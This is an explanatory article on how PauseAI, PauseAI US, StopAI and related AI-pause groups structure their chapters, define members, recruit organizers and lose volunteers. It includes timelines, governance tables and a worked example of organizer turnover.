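# How PauseAI, StopAI and similar groups organize chapters, count members and keep volunteers

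## The groups that campaign for an AI pause and how they began

PauseAI is an international federation of mostly volunteer groups that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful artificial intelligence (AI) until people know how to build it safely. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. PauseAI US, an American nonprofit led by Holly Elmore, is a separate organization. StopAI, also American, began in 2024. Its founders had taken part in PauseAI but left over whether activists should break the law.

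### What the groups ask for

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which a handful of companies train at great expense. A pause would stop those companies from training stronger ones. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter. In it, the institute asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed the letter.

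The letter inspired PauseAI's name, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). Unlike the letter, PauseAI addresses governments instead of companies and sets a condition for ending the pause instead of a date. Its public statement calls for an international treaty to pause "the training of the most powerful general AI systems" until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. In September 2025, PauseAI removed the word "temporary" from the statement because some readers took it to mean that the safety problem would soon be solved, and it offered existing signatories the chance to withdraw. PauseAI's longer proposal adds an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Developers could then train a general system only if they could guarantee its safety.

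PauseAI members insist that a person can sign the statement and still use a chatbot every day. After the AI policy newsletter Transformer published *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* in November 2025, PauseAI members complained about the label "anti-AI", and the newsletter added a clarification that not all the groups oppose all forms of AI. StopAI wants a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do most intellectual work as well as people can.

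### From a chat server to an international group

Meindertsma was a database engineer who ran a small software company and had co-founded Argu, an online platform for involving citizens in public decisions. He had read about AI safety for several years before he acted, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking, which interviewed him. He put his job on hold, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, and the group's first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

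He first built a server on Discord, a free chat service that divides conversation into topic channels. People found it online, joined, and met on a weekly call. Some lived in countries where nobody else was active and started alone, handing out flyers or writing to politicians. Most had never organized anything. As more people joined them, they set up their own servers and weekly calls, and several of these groups grew into national chapters.

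Starting this way takes almost no money, but a country's whole presence may depend on one person's spare time. PauseAI ran this way for about two years before it could pay for much help. Two contractors then helped to stage PauseCon, a training conference for volunteers that drew a little over 50 people to London in June 2025. In December 2025 Maxime Fournes, who had led the French chapter, took over from Meindertsma as chief executive, and Meindertsma stayed on as chair of the board.

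### The American groups

Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who had worked on wild animal welfare, started PauseAI US in response to the same open letter. She writes in *Holly Elmore*, a Future of Life Institute profile, that the letter showed her an approach nobody was trying. Her organization lobbies elected officials and builds local groups in the United States.

PauseAI's international centre, the Dutch foundation PauseAI Global, was registered after both PauseAI US and PauseAI UK. This order is evidence against the view, often held by outsiders, that PauseAI US is the American branch of a Dutch parent. PauseAI's *Legal Information* dates the foundation to February 2024, nine months after PauseAI was founded in Utrecht. An older version of the page, PauseAI's *Legal information*, shows that PauseAI US had registered in California twenty days before the foundation, and that PauseAI UK,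 a British company, was older than either.

In practice, the separation between PauseAI and PauseAI US was unclear. PauseAI's *About Us* page listed Elmore in the international leadership team in November 2025, but by early 2026 it had moved her to the list of national chapters. Around the start of September 2026, the two organizations fell out publicly. *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, shared an email in which PauseAI's chief executive told supporters that it no longer endorsed the current leadership of PauseAI US, and objected to attacks on people's character.

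Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who favoured civil disobedience, founded StopAI. Goldman reports that, according to StopAI, the group removed both men in 2025. Five co-leaders ran it in April 2026.

The press also mentions several related groups alongside these. ControlAI, founded in 2023, lobbies lawmakers and buys advertising but holds no demonstrations. Pull the Plug, a newer group, campaigns against harms that AI already causes. It helped PauseAI UK organize a march through King's Cross in London in February 2026, which *One year of PauseAI UK* describes as the largest protest yet to deal only with the risks of AI.

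| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter | Goldman |
| May 2023 | Meindertsma founds PauseAI; first protest, in Brussels | PauseAI |
| November 2023 | Protest outside the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England | PauseAI |
| 28 December 2023 | PauseAI UK becomes a company | PauseAI |
| 24 January 2024 | PauseAI US registers in California | PauseAI |
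| 13 February 2024 | PauseAI Global becomes a Dutch foundation | PauseAI |
| 2024 | Kirchner and Reichstadter launch StopAI | Goldman |
| May 2024 | Protests in thirteen countries before the AI summit in Seoul | PauseAI |
| February 2025 | A larger international protest at the time of the French AI summit; Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo join | PauseAI |
| June 2025 | Protest at Google DeepMind's London office; first PauseCon | PauseAI |
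| September 2025 | A Future of Life Institute grant lets PauseAI advertise four paid posts | PauseAI |
| February 2026 | About 300 people march in London | *One year of PauseAI UK* |
| About September 2026 | PauseAI withdraws its endorsement of PauseAI US's leaders | *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* |

### Networks, foundations, associations and federations

The word "group" covers several kinds of organization, and they differ mainly in who can make a decision and who can undo it.

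An informal network is a group of people who act together under a shared name without a legal entity behind it. PauseAI was one in the summer of 2023, with a server and a weekly call. Anyone can start such a network in an afternoon, but it has trouble employing people or accepting large grants, and it has no formal rules for deciding who speaks for it when members disagree.

PauseAI Global is a registered Dutch foundation (*stichting*) with three unpaid board members, who must spend its money on its legal purpose. Its charity status lets donors deduct their gifts from tax. A Dutch foundation has no members in the legal sense, so PauseAI Global's volunteers have no automatic right to vote the board out.

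Members of a membership association join formally, usually pay dues, and elect its leaders. PauseAI France comes closest to this among the pause groups because it has paying members, but a group that collects dues is not a membership association unless its members can also vote.

PauseAI as a whole now works as a federation, in which units that run themselves share a name, rules and some central services. Its national chapters choose and run their own campaigns and accept a shared set of founding documents.

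One group can contain several of these forms. PauseAI is a federation with a central foundation, a French chapter with paying members, and small circles in other countries that still work much as Meindertsma's server did in 2023. A volunteer in Paris may therefore belong to PauseAI on quite different terms from a volunteer in a city with no chapter.

### Supporters, volunteers, organizers, members and staff

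Supporters of these groups have signed a petition, subscribed to a newsletter or joined an online channel, but do no regular work. Active volunteers give unpaid time, though the minimum ranges from an occasional hour to a full working week, depending on the source. Organizers are volunteers who take responsibility for other people's work, for instance by leading a city group. Paid staff do similar work for a salary.

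Paid membership is separate from this ladder. Someone can pay dues for years without attending a meeting, and an organizer who runs a city group may pay nothing.

Until late 2025, PauseAI described how supporters become volunteers as follows. A newcomer signs up on the website or on Discord, and an automatic message alerts the onboarding team. A volunteer from that team contacts the newcomer and proposes a one-to-one call. On the call, the volunteer suggests joining an existing local group, starting one, or joining one of the international teams, each of which has a leader and a defined task such as software or communications. People can drop out at every step, by never answering the message, missing the call, or agreeing to join a group that then does not meet.

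The count at one step is therefore a poor guide to the count at the next. A signature total also still includes people who signed in 2023 and have since lost interest, unless they ask to be removed, whereas a count of this month's active volunteers falls as soon as people stop. The categories overlap too, so adding signers, Discord accounts and volunteers together counts the most committed people three times.

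"Member" has no consistent definition. In its September 2025 newsletter, PauseAI announced over 600 members and over 700 signatures on its statement, but did not say who counted as a member. Grace (2026), in *Memo*, proposes a group called Firebell, which people would join as members by endorsing a statement that AI poses a dire threat to humanity, whereas endorsing PauseAI's statement makes someone a signer.

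The definition of a member mattered in April 2026, after an attempted firebombing of the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. PauseAI said that the suspect had joined its public Discord server two years earlier and posted 34 messages. Goldman reports that the group also said he had never been a member. Elmore added that he had gone no further in the onboarding process. Both statements can be true, because an account on the public server makes someone a supporter at most. A headcount based on Discord accounts would still include him.

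### A worried public and small groups

In a poll of 2,140 American adults from late September 2026, 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Of all American adults, 64% would be roughly 170 million people. If one in ten thousand of them gave an evening a week to the cause, the American groups would have about 17,000 active volunteers. For comparison, the record London march, in a city of some nine million, drew about 300 people.

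Some of this gap is to be expected, because answering a poll takes seconds and commits nobody to anything, and a person can find the pace of AI too fast without wanting a treaty to stop it. Every movement has far more sympathizers than people who work for it. People can dispute why the pause groups have converted so few, and how much this is due to the way they recruit, organize and keep people.

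Two rival explanations place the cause largely outside the groups' control. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, argues that large majorities already think AI is advancing dangerously fast but that the issue "isn't yet extremely important to them". If so, even a very well-run chapter would stay small until people cared more. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, blames a lack of money, saying that grassroots groups have received very little compared with the rest of the AI safety field. Gates founded such a group and is not a neutral judge, but a shortage of money would plausibly have this effect because groups need someone to answer sign-up messages.

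The explanations overlap. A group without staff answers newcomers slowly and loses some of them, so what looks like bad organizing is partly a lack of money. Public indifference can also contribute to poor retention, because volunteers may give up sooner if their friends find the subject remote.

Still, these explanations lead to different expectations. If public concern limits growth, chapters in countries with similar opinions should be of similar size, and should grow and shrink together as the news changes. If money is the limit, growth should follow grants. If organizing matters a good deal in its own right, chapters with similar public opinion and budgets should come to differ in size, with those that lose the fewest volunteers growing larger than the rest. Climate and anti-nuclear campaigns offer a further check, because they also began with a few volunteers and a much larger number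 of worried people, and some of them grew very fast.

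## How PauseAI governs its national chapters

A chapter's size may depend partly on what PauseAI Global gives it and asks of it. Until late 2025, PauseAI Global gave chapters a lot of help and asked for little in return. It then replaced its large, loosely organized leadership with three paid executives and began setting written conditions for using its name. Chapters still run their own campaigns, but volunteers have no vote on the conditions.

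### The change of leadership in December 2025

Before the change, around twenty people shaped PauseAI's direction, and a different mix of them came to each meeting. PauseAI's list of leaders from that period included the heads of volunteer teams, such as software and onboarding, alongside the heads of the American, British and French organizations. Much of the discussion took place on Discord. Active volunteers could easily take part in decisions, but the outcome could depend on who attended.

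Before Fournes took over, Meindertsma was both chief executive and chair of the board, so he led the body that supervised him. The two jobs are now separate.

Fournes works with two other executives, organizing director Irina Tavera and communications director Jonathan Moody. Tavera supports the chapters and manages the chapter heads PauseAI Global employs, while Moody handles messaging and the press. According to PauseAI's description of the new structure, the board approves the strategy, the annual budget and major structural changes but stays out of daily work.

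Senior volunteers now have an invitation-only advisory council that meets monthly. Members can challenge any proposal, but the council's rule is to "disagree and commit", so they go along with the executives' decisions even when they argued against them.

The volunteer teams that work for PauseAI Global lost some independence too. Under the old system, PauseAI gave each team its own Discord channel and shared folder and let it organize its own work. Now a paid staff member is responsible for each team, though a volunteer may lead it from day to day.

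| Matter | Who decides | Who else has a part |
|---|---|---|
| International strategy | Executive team | The board approves it; the advisory council comments |
| Annual budget | Board | The chief executive manages it |
| Themes of international campaigns | Executive team | Chapter heads give their views |
| How a campaign runs in one country | National chapter | The organizing director coaches |
| National events, lobbying and local strategy | National chapter | PauseAI Global checks that they fit its strategy |
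| Whether a new local group may use PauseAI's resources | Head of the country's chapter, or the organizing director | |

### How a country group becomes a chapter

Founding a national group used to be quick. Under PauseAI's earlier guide, a founder opened a project channel on Discord, contacted an "Oversight team" for help and an email address, and started making flyers and recruiting. The guide didn't require founders to sign an agreement or meet monthly targets. Even then, PauseAI promised to coach and monitor national groups to keep them in line with its strategy. PauseAI therefore sought central direction before its new leadership added written commitments and a way to check them.

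The current route, set out in PauseAI's newer guide for national groups, has more stages:

1. A would-be founder writes to Fournes. PauseAI Global holds a first meeting, contacts everyone in the country who has already signed up, and helps to assemble a founding team.
2. The team writes a national strategy. It covers the opportunities and obstacles in the country and where the chapter should be in twelve months.
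3. The team divides up the work. A chapter must have a national lead, who deals with PauseAI Global, and a communications lead, though one person can hold several roles.
4. The team produces a logo, flyers and a web page, opens a group chat, and picks one or two social media platforms.
5. The group plans its first month, with a strategy meeting, a social event, a recruitment target, a signature drive and one joint action such as handing out flyers.

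To count as a chapter, the group must also sign a memorandum of understanding with PauseAI Global and adopt the federation's founding documents. These are a mission statement, core values, PauseAI's public positions, messaging guidance, and a code of conduct that every member signs. A chapter can add to these documents but cannot contradict them. For example, it could campaign about jobs but could not drop the demand for a pause. Registering as a legal entity is optional.

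The Federation Charter (PauseAI, 2026), dated 26 March, describes a chapter as a formally recognized group that has shown it can run sustained campaigns and keep a core team together. Chapters get more support than informal local groups and carry more responsibility for the movement's reputation. Groups that do not want the extra duties can remain informal communities and use PauseAI's materials with permission.

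### The monthly programme

PauseAI expects a lot of its volunteer chapters. Each month a chapter's leaders hold a strategy meeting, share the notes with PauseAI Global, and meet the organizing director. The chapter collects at least 20 signatures for PauseAI's statement or an approved national version, holds a social event, and carries out one campaign action. It posts on social media three or four times a week and keeps in touch with journalists. It also holds a public protest every quarter.

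PauseAI sets higher recruitment targets for larger chapters, but the smallest chapters have the highest targets relative to their size. A chapter with up to 20 active people should bring in at least five sign-ups a month, and a chapter with more than 50 should bring in at least 20. A chapter of ten therefore needs one sign-up a month for every two active people, while a chapter of 100 needs one for every five. PauseAI does not say how many hours someone must contribute to count as active.

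PauseAI calls these figures targets and accepts that some chapters will miss them. If a chapter falls short for three months without getting in touch, the organizing director contacts it. The chapter may then get help to rebuild or return to being an informal community. The rule does not apply to chapters that miss their targets but stay in touch with PauseAI Global. It therefore mainly identifies chapters that have stopped communicating, and the programme is less strict than the list of duties suggests.

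### What PauseAI Global supplies and what chapters decide

PauseAI Global runs the website and chat server through which many volunteers arrive, and it passes newcomers' details to the chapter in their country. It also supplies email addresses, flyers, posters, small grants and coaching. In 2026 it added Activoice, a tool that lets supporters send a personalized email to their elected representatives in under a minute. Each chapter chooses which politicians the tool targets.

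This help matters most to people who have never lobbied anyone. In a comment on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a mid-2026 fundraising post by PauseAI Global's leaders, a co-founder of PauseAI Australia recalled spending about six hours on a first email to a politician, only for the meeting that followed to go badly. The chapter now shares sample emails, and an experienced volunteer can accompany a beginner to a first meeting. The co-founder said that advice and materials from PauseAI Global had helped, but that much of the improvement came from the chapter's members comparing the replies they received.

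Chapters adapt the international strategy to their country, organize their own national events, lobbying and media work, and may raise their own money. In Germany, 152 professors signed the chapter's statement calling for limits on dangerous AI. The French chapter asked candidates in municipal elections to make pledges on AI safety. It also designed a separate campaign about the G7 summit for other chapters to copy, so ideas can spread between chapters without starting at PauseAI Global.

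Local groups pass regional press requests to their national chapter, and chapters pass important ones to Moody. Benjamin Schmidt, who co-leads PauseAI Germany, said in the same discussion that a local group would bring him a sufficiently important press or policy question, and he would take it to PauseAI Global. The chapter's communications lead remains the main contact for the national press, so someone has to judge which requests are important enough to pass on. A chapter that judges wrongly could commit the whole federation to a position in a single interview, but one that passes on every request could miss a journalist's deadline.

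### How PauseAI Global enforces the rules

PauseAI Global governs its national chapters mainly through a brand licence, an agreement that lets a chapter use the PauseAI name and that PauseAI Global can revoke. It also wants to own the web domains, social media accounts, shared tools and communication channels that chapters use, so that it can grant or withdraw them. In mid-2026 it had not finished taking these over, so a chapter with its own website and accounts could lose the right to the name and still reach its followers.

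PauseAI Global also employs directors to run the chapters it considers strategically important. Other chapters have a volunteer leader or pay one themselves. The directors it employs answer to Tavera, so PauseAI Global can change the direction of their chapters without acting on the licence. The charter refers to respecting the "sovereignty" of local groups and chapters, which is hard to reconcile with PauseAI Global's presumed ability to dismiss these directors.

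The power to revoke a chapter's licence gives PauseAI Global less leverage over large chapters than over small ones. If it fell out with PauseAI France, which has more than a hundred paying members and employs its own staff, revoking the licence would mean losing the federation's strongest European chapter, at least for a time, and the French organizers could carry on under another name. A chapter of five volunteers who depend on PauseAI Global for sign-ups and an email address would find it much harder to resist, but it could also do less damage.

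### Growth without drift?

PauseAI's leaders argue that this structure lets the movement grow quickly without losing its purpose. They think a movement run entirely by its members is easy for outsiders to take over and struggles to coordinate, while one run entirely from the top costs too much and lacks legitimacy. They say a federation should give local organizers room to act but stop chapters from using the PauseAI name for other causes.

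The evidence for faster growth is weak so far. A newsletter from before the change, PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*, announced new groups in Canada, Serbia, Romania and India, which brought the total to 15. Half a year later, in mid-2026, PauseAI's leaders put the number at "more than fifteen", so it had apparently changed little. They also said they had not yet built an organized presence in Asia, which suggests that the Indian group had not become established.

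Growth inside a chapter may be a better measure. PauseAI France had started ten local groups since December, but it was already among the strongest chapters, and Fournes had built much of it under the old system. PauseAI's leaders acknowledge that chapters planned most of their visible successes of early 2026, including the London march, before the new structure was in place.

Twelve chapters joined a campaign around the AI summit in India in February 2026, a month before the date on the charter, and supporters sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. The campaign is good evidence that chapters will cooperate when someone offers them a plan and a usable tool, but we can infer little from it about whether they need a revocable licence to do so.

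Chapters risk drifting from PauseAI's focus on human extinction. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join the chapter care much less about extinction than about other complaints against AI. The chapter accepts them but keeps its message to politicians and journalists on extinction. In London, an attendee at the February march complained that PauseAI's own speaker had not mentioned extinction. PauseAI had organized the march with groups that campaign on other harms, so the speaker may have left it out on purpose. Either way, a founding document can set a chapter's official position more easily than it can control what speakers emphasize to a mixed crowd.

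Contact between chapters may prevent some mistakes more easily than a contract. PauseAI Australia's co-founder described taking a volunteer's idea for ethical investment guidelines to a meeting of national representatives. Within minutes, a representative from another country who had experience of climate campaigning warned that AI companies could set up a sham body to certify themselves, and gave examples of greenwashing, in which firms exaggerate their environmental record.

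### The costs to chapters and volunteers

A chapter that relies on PauseAI Global for money is also at risk when PauseAI Global runs short. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, PauseAI Global could fund PauseAI UK only until the end of June 2026. In mid-2026, PauseAI Global expected its own money to run out in October. PauseAI France was better protected because it had its own income, and it was still organizing in November. *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026) reported its call for a march on 14 November from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese embassy to demand an international treaty.

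Volunteers have little formal power over PauseAI Global. They do not elect the executives or the board, and they cannot put themselves forward for the advisory council. A chapter could give its own members a vote, but not over PauseAI Global. Nobody elected the old leadership team of about twenty people either, but that system let committed volunteers sit in the meetings where the organization decided its direction, whereas the council can only advise. Volunteers who disagree with the executives can still leave, which gives them some influence because the movement runs on unpaid work.

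The structure also does not settle who would keep a chapter's supporters after a split. Volunteers often join because of a local organizer, but many first sign up through the international website. If a chapter lost its licence, PauseAI Global could contact the people who had signed up on its site, and the chapter could contact those it had met in person. Many would hear from both and have to choose. Something similar happened in the United States in 2026, although PauseAI Global had much less control there from the start.

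### PauseAI US, the exception

PauseAI US is slightly older than the Dutch foundation, according to PauseAI's legal information, so it did not break away from a parent organization. The two were legally separate from the beginning.

In practice, PauseAI and PauseAI US were much closer, and an outsider could reasonably have taken PauseAI US for a chapter. According to an old list of PauseAI's teams, Felix De Simone of PauseAI US led the international team in which local organizers shared their experience. Even after Fournes took over, PauseAI described PauseAI US as one of the national organizations that run their own campaigns "while we coordinate globally". Its newer guide for national groups also listed the United States among the few that were not run entirely by volunteers.

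By mid-2026, PauseAI Global was distancing itself from PauseAI US. In its fundraising post, it described PauseAI US as a distinct entity with different leaders and a different approach, and wrote almost nothing else about it. Dave Kasten, who works in AI safety, objected that nobody could judge PauseAI Global without knowing what PauseAI US had done, and that the post omitted how closely the two had once worked together.

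Kasten complained mainly about Elmore's social media posts. He said she had repeatedly attacked him for going to a conference that employees of the AI company Anthropic also attended, and had likened him to a defender of slavery. He wrote that he had asked both organizations to oppose such attacks and that both had refused. He also quoted Elmore as saying that her posts represented the worldview of PauseAI US. Even so, he called other members of her team decent people and said he had told some donors that PauseAI US suited their values.

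An employee of PauseAI US replied that its top priority was getting volunteers to meet congressional staff in their home districts. The employee also defended Elmore's central claim that it is morally wrong for people to work for a company whose products they believe may destroy humanity. Elmore thinks there is no polite way to make this criticism because the people it targets do not want to hear it. A commenter summarized her reasoning as being that polite objections are too easy to ignore in an emergency, and that public confrontation also brings in donations and recruits.

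The two organizations also disagreed about whom to persuade. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore wrote that she no longer thought persuading effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and careers and who fund much AI safety work, was worth her time. PauseAI Global was still asking them for money. After the attacks on Altman and his home in April 2026, it published *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*. Each approach might have worked for a separate group, but because the two organizations shared a name, the confrontational one put off people PauseAI Global was trying to reach.

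When PauseAI Global first replied to Kasten, a staff member asked for time, saying that Fournes knew the history best and would answer when he returned from leave. Around the start of September, PauseAI Global then sent the email withdrawing its endorsement of PauseAI US. In the passages that commenters quote under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, PauseAI Global said that attacking people's character was contrary to its commitment to nonviolence, and that activists should criticize harmful actions rather than the people behind them.

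Many commenters accepted the decision but disputed the argument for it. Several pointed out that people judge character by actions, which makes the two hard to separate, and one called it absurd to treat criticism of someone's character as a kind of violence. Others read the email as a tactful description of a wider problem with Elmore's conduct. Commenters disagreed sharply about her call for "Nuremberg trials" of people who work at AI companies, which some read as a threat and others as a demand for lawful prosecution. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early voice on the risks of AI, said that in PauseAI Global's position he would be frantic to cut ties and would probably change the organization's name to do it.

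The discussion of a new name shows how little control PauseAI Global had. One commenter suggested that a funder might persuade Elmore to give up the PauseAI US name in return for help founding her own group. Another worried that PauseAI Global would reward the behaviour it objected to if it changed its own name. Neither idea would make much sense if PauseAI Global could have taken the American name back, as it hopes to be able to do with its chapters.

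PauseAI Global also told supporters that it looked forward to working with "those of you based in the US". So American volunteers could work with either organization, but PauseAI Global no longer had an American partner it was willing to endorse. One potential donor had already said they were not contributing mainly because PauseAI was absent from the United States and China, the countries that matter most to a treaty.

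## How local groups start and why some fold

A local PauseAI group can begin with two people and a group chat. PauseAI's guide for local organizers tells founders to set up a chat on whichever app is popular locally, post the invitation link on PauseAI's Discord server, find a partner, get some training, and contact the national group if there is one. Moderators then add the group to PauseAI's website. A founder could do most of this in an evening, but keeping the group meeting a year later is much harder, and chapters differ in how much they help with that.

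### Germany: help with the first event

In Germany, one of a city's volunteers usually becomes the local leader, or the national chapter finds a leader through local effective altruism and AI safety communities. A volunteer who works full time on local groups then plans a first event with people in the city, travels there, and helps them hand out flyers and advertise online. On 18 May, PauseAI (2026) announced Munich's first meeting, which was in German and aimed at a general audience, with a short presentation, a discussion and a workshop.

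After its first event, the group joins a monthly call with other local groups, and the national chapter starts tracking its performance indicators. The chapter suggests meeting topics and activities if a group wants them. Many groups try their own ideas instead, and the chapter can repeat the successful ones in other groups. If a leader has to leave, the chapter steps in to keep the group stable.

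This procedure suits beginners because an experienced person accompanies them when they run their first public meeting. The calls and indicators also let the chapter notice that a group is struggling while someone in it can still be reached. However, the procedure comes from PauseAI's own leaders, including Schmidt, and their description does not include how many groups have continued after their first leader left.

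It also relies heavily on the full-time volunteer. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, shows that PauseAI Germany had 101 members in January 2026 and received no dues or donations in 2025, so it would struggle to hire a replacement. The chapter gained another full-time organizer after a PauseAI conference in Brussels in February 2026, which should make it safer if the two can do each other's work. If they can't, the German method still makes each city less dependent on one local person, but all the cities depend somewhat on the same volunteer.

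### Britain and France

PauseAI UK launches a local group once a city has a "critical mass" of enthusiastic volunteers, a threshold that *One year of PauseAI UK* does not quantify. The group has three main jobs from the start. Members give a standard talk about AI risk to different audiences, lobby local politicians, and advertise protests and help people travel to them. The chapter wants as many members as possible to meet their own member of Parliament, preferably in person.

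A group that starts with several keen people is less likely to collapse when one of them leaves, but few cities may have that many. In mid-2026 Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, estimated that about 20 volunteers gave it more than three hours a month behind the scenes. If a group needed only four such people, 20 would be enough for five groups at most, and a large share of them probably live in London. A keen person in a smaller city might wait a long time for others to join them. PauseAI UK now has an online platform, Catalyse, where they can pick up tasks or start a project and recruit others to it.

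PauseAI France, which has its own paid staff, launched ten new local groups between December 2025 and mid-2026. During the federation's campaign about AI and jobs, it held demonstrations in three cities at once, which suggests that it had capable organizers in each.

The French figure is the best evidence that a chapter can start groups quickly, but it's too early to know whether they will last, because by mid-2026 even the oldest of the ten was about half a year old. Many founders can keep a group going on enthusiasm for six months, and fewer will have changed jobs or moved away by then than later on.

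### The American local leader

PauseAI US looks for a local leader first, sometimes before a city has a group. In April 2025, De Simone asked for volunteers who could give 5 to 10 hours a week, in *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders*. Later adverts listed 5 to 15 hours. One of them, PauseAI US's *Local Group Leader* (2025), was for someone in or near Tampa, Florida, as part of a plan to reach more cities. Points of Light's *PauseAI US*, a page on a volunteering website, listed vacancies in about a dozen places at once, including four cities in Texas. A vacancy can mean that a city has never had a group or that its leader has left.

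Leading a local group is unpaid and involves many duties. According to PauseAI US's *Volunteer Opportunity*, the leader recruits and coordinates volunteers, lobbies elected officials, collects signatures, gets to know activist groups and journalists, keeps in touch with the national office, and promotes events on social media. At five hours a week, the leader has less than an hour for each duty. PauseAI's guide suggests dividing similar work among four volunteers, who would handle the media, other organizations, congressional offices and events, but a new American leader has to do that work while recruiting them.

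In the adverts, PauseAI US asks for strong organizing skills and experience of grassroots activism, though it also offers training. Its April 2025 call was less demanding and was open to both undergraduates with a few months of campus organizing and advocates with decades of experience. In Germany, the visiting volunteer supplies much of the experience that PauseAI US asks of its leaders, so a beginner probably needs more support than the adverts imply.

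PauseAI US wants constituents to meet their own representatives, which is a good reason to spread thinly across the country. A hundred volunteers in San Francisco are little help in reaching a representative from Tampa. A small group in a new district may therefore be worth starting even if it has a fair chance of folding.

A national office that recruits chapter leaders through applications also has to answer the applicants. *Best way to start a local group*, a LessWrong post, describes applying to start a chapter and still waiting for a reply more than a month later. By then the applicant had discovered that the application had gone to PauseAI US, not to PauseAI, where they had volunteered before. They set up a local coffee meetup in the meantime, but complained that "my energy is mostly being wasted".

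This is only one case, and the post does not explain the delay. Staffing may have contributed. In November 2024, PauseAI US (2024) had a team of three, and De Simone, its organizing director, was also lobbying Congress in Washington. He had met with 16 congressional offices since August and hoped to reach more than 50 others in the next six months. He was still the contact for questions about the Tampa post in September 2025. PauseAI has a similar problem outside the United States. Its leaders said in mid-2026 that newcomers were arriving faster than the federation could take them in, although some chapters had room for more.

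### Counting the American groups

In late 2024, PauseAI US described protests and lobbying as its two main programmes. It also helped people run their own local communities through its Discord server, but didn't say how many groups there were. Local groups have since become one of its three main programmes, and the number of groups it reports has risen quickly.

| Date | American local groups | Source |
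|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No figure | PauseAI US |
| By July 2025 | Groups in 9 cities | PauseAI US |
| By March 2026 | Active in 20 cities | *Local Group Leader* |
| By May 2026 | More than 50 groups founded, in 25 states | PauseAI US |

The last three figures come from undated web pages, so each could be older than the date by which its page was online. *Local Group Leader* is also a machine-written summary of an advert on an effective altruism website.

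The figure of 20 is the number of cities where PauseAI US was active, while the 50 is the number of groups it says it has founded, including any that have since disbanded. The difference does not mean that PauseAI US started 30 groups in the spring of 2026. Both figures could be accurate if some groups had folded, if several shared a city, or if the figure of 20 was out of date. PauseAI US has clearly grown since mid-2025, but the number of groups still meeting could be well below 50.

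### Groups that never take off or fizzle out

Some groups fail before they get started because their founders hand out flyers to people who aren't interested and write to local organizations that never reply. PauseAI advises founders to start with friends, classmates and colleagues, who often make the best volunteers, and to invite them to a particular meeting instead of asking for general support. Groups also lose people through small practical mistakes. According to PauseAI's guide, a surprising number of newcomers give up if they have only a street address and can't find the group's table inside the building.

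Other groups attract plenty of people but give them nothing definite to do. The guide advises organizers to meet volunteers one to one, agree on a task that suits them, and end each group meeting by having everyone name what they will do before the next one. Ten half-hour conversations a month would take five hours, which is a full week's hours for an American leader at the lower end of the range.

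A group can also start well and then "fizzle out" as volunteers lose interest. The guide treats some of this as inevitable and recommends social events, a real say in decisions, and enjoyable tasks. It also tells organizers to keep recruiting after the launch, which is probably the most important advice for a small group because even a popular organizer can't stop volunteers from moving away.

### When an organizer leaves

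PauseAI's leaders have acknowledged that chapters and local groups have ended because one or two main volunteers got busy for a while or moved away. They described the movement's early growth as partly due to chance, with small events in people's lives deciding whether a group survived.

Even a national chapter can suffer when its main organizer is busy. Miller ran PauseAI UK largely by himself until about mid-2025. The group's February 2025 protest was smaller than its general trend suggested, and Miller said he had been busy and had put far less work into it than usual. He said turnout always depended heavily on how much work went into organizing. PauseAI UK recovered because Miller later had more time. If he had moved abroad, someone else would have had to learn the job, probably with little warning.

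A calculation shows why the guide tells founders to find a partner. Suppose, for illustration, that each organizer independently has a 40% chance of leaving within a year. A group with one organizer then has a 40% chance of losing its leadership. The chance of losing every organizer falls to 16% with two (0.4 × 0.4) and 6.4% with three (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4).

These lower figures assume that organizers leave independently of one another, which is usually not true in a small group. If one of three organizers burns out, the other two have to take on the work and become more likely to burn out too. A quarrel can drive out several people in a week. Three students who start a group together may all graduate in the same summer.

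Suppose the three organizers in the example have a 10% chance each year of a quarrel so bad that they all leave. In a year without one, each independently has a one-in-three chance of leaving for some other reason. Each person's overall chance of leaving is still 40%, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4. But the chance of losing all three is now 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/27, or about 13%, which is about twice the earlier figure. If the three always left together, the risk would be 40%, the same as for a group with a single organizer.

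Extra organizers help most when they would leave for different reasons. A student, a parent with a settled job and a retired person are less likely to all leave at the same time than three friends from the same course. Organizers also need to know how to do each other's work. A group with three organizers may still stop meeting if only one of them has the contact list and knows who books the room.

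A group is much more likely to lose one organizer than all of them. If each organizer independently has a 40% chance of leaving within a year, a group of three has a 78% chance of losing at least one, so it will need a replacement in most years. If PauseAI US had 50 groups with one leader each, and leaders left at the same rate, it would need about 20 new leaders a year to keep all the groups going.

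A group can survive the loss of all its leaders if someone outside it finds a successor, as the German chapter tries to do. This depends on the outside helpers staying. In October 2024, PauseAI listed Guido Reichstadter as leader of the volunteer team that helped people start local groups and ran meetings for their organizers. Reichstadter co-founded StopAI that year.

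## Who counts as a member, and how many there are

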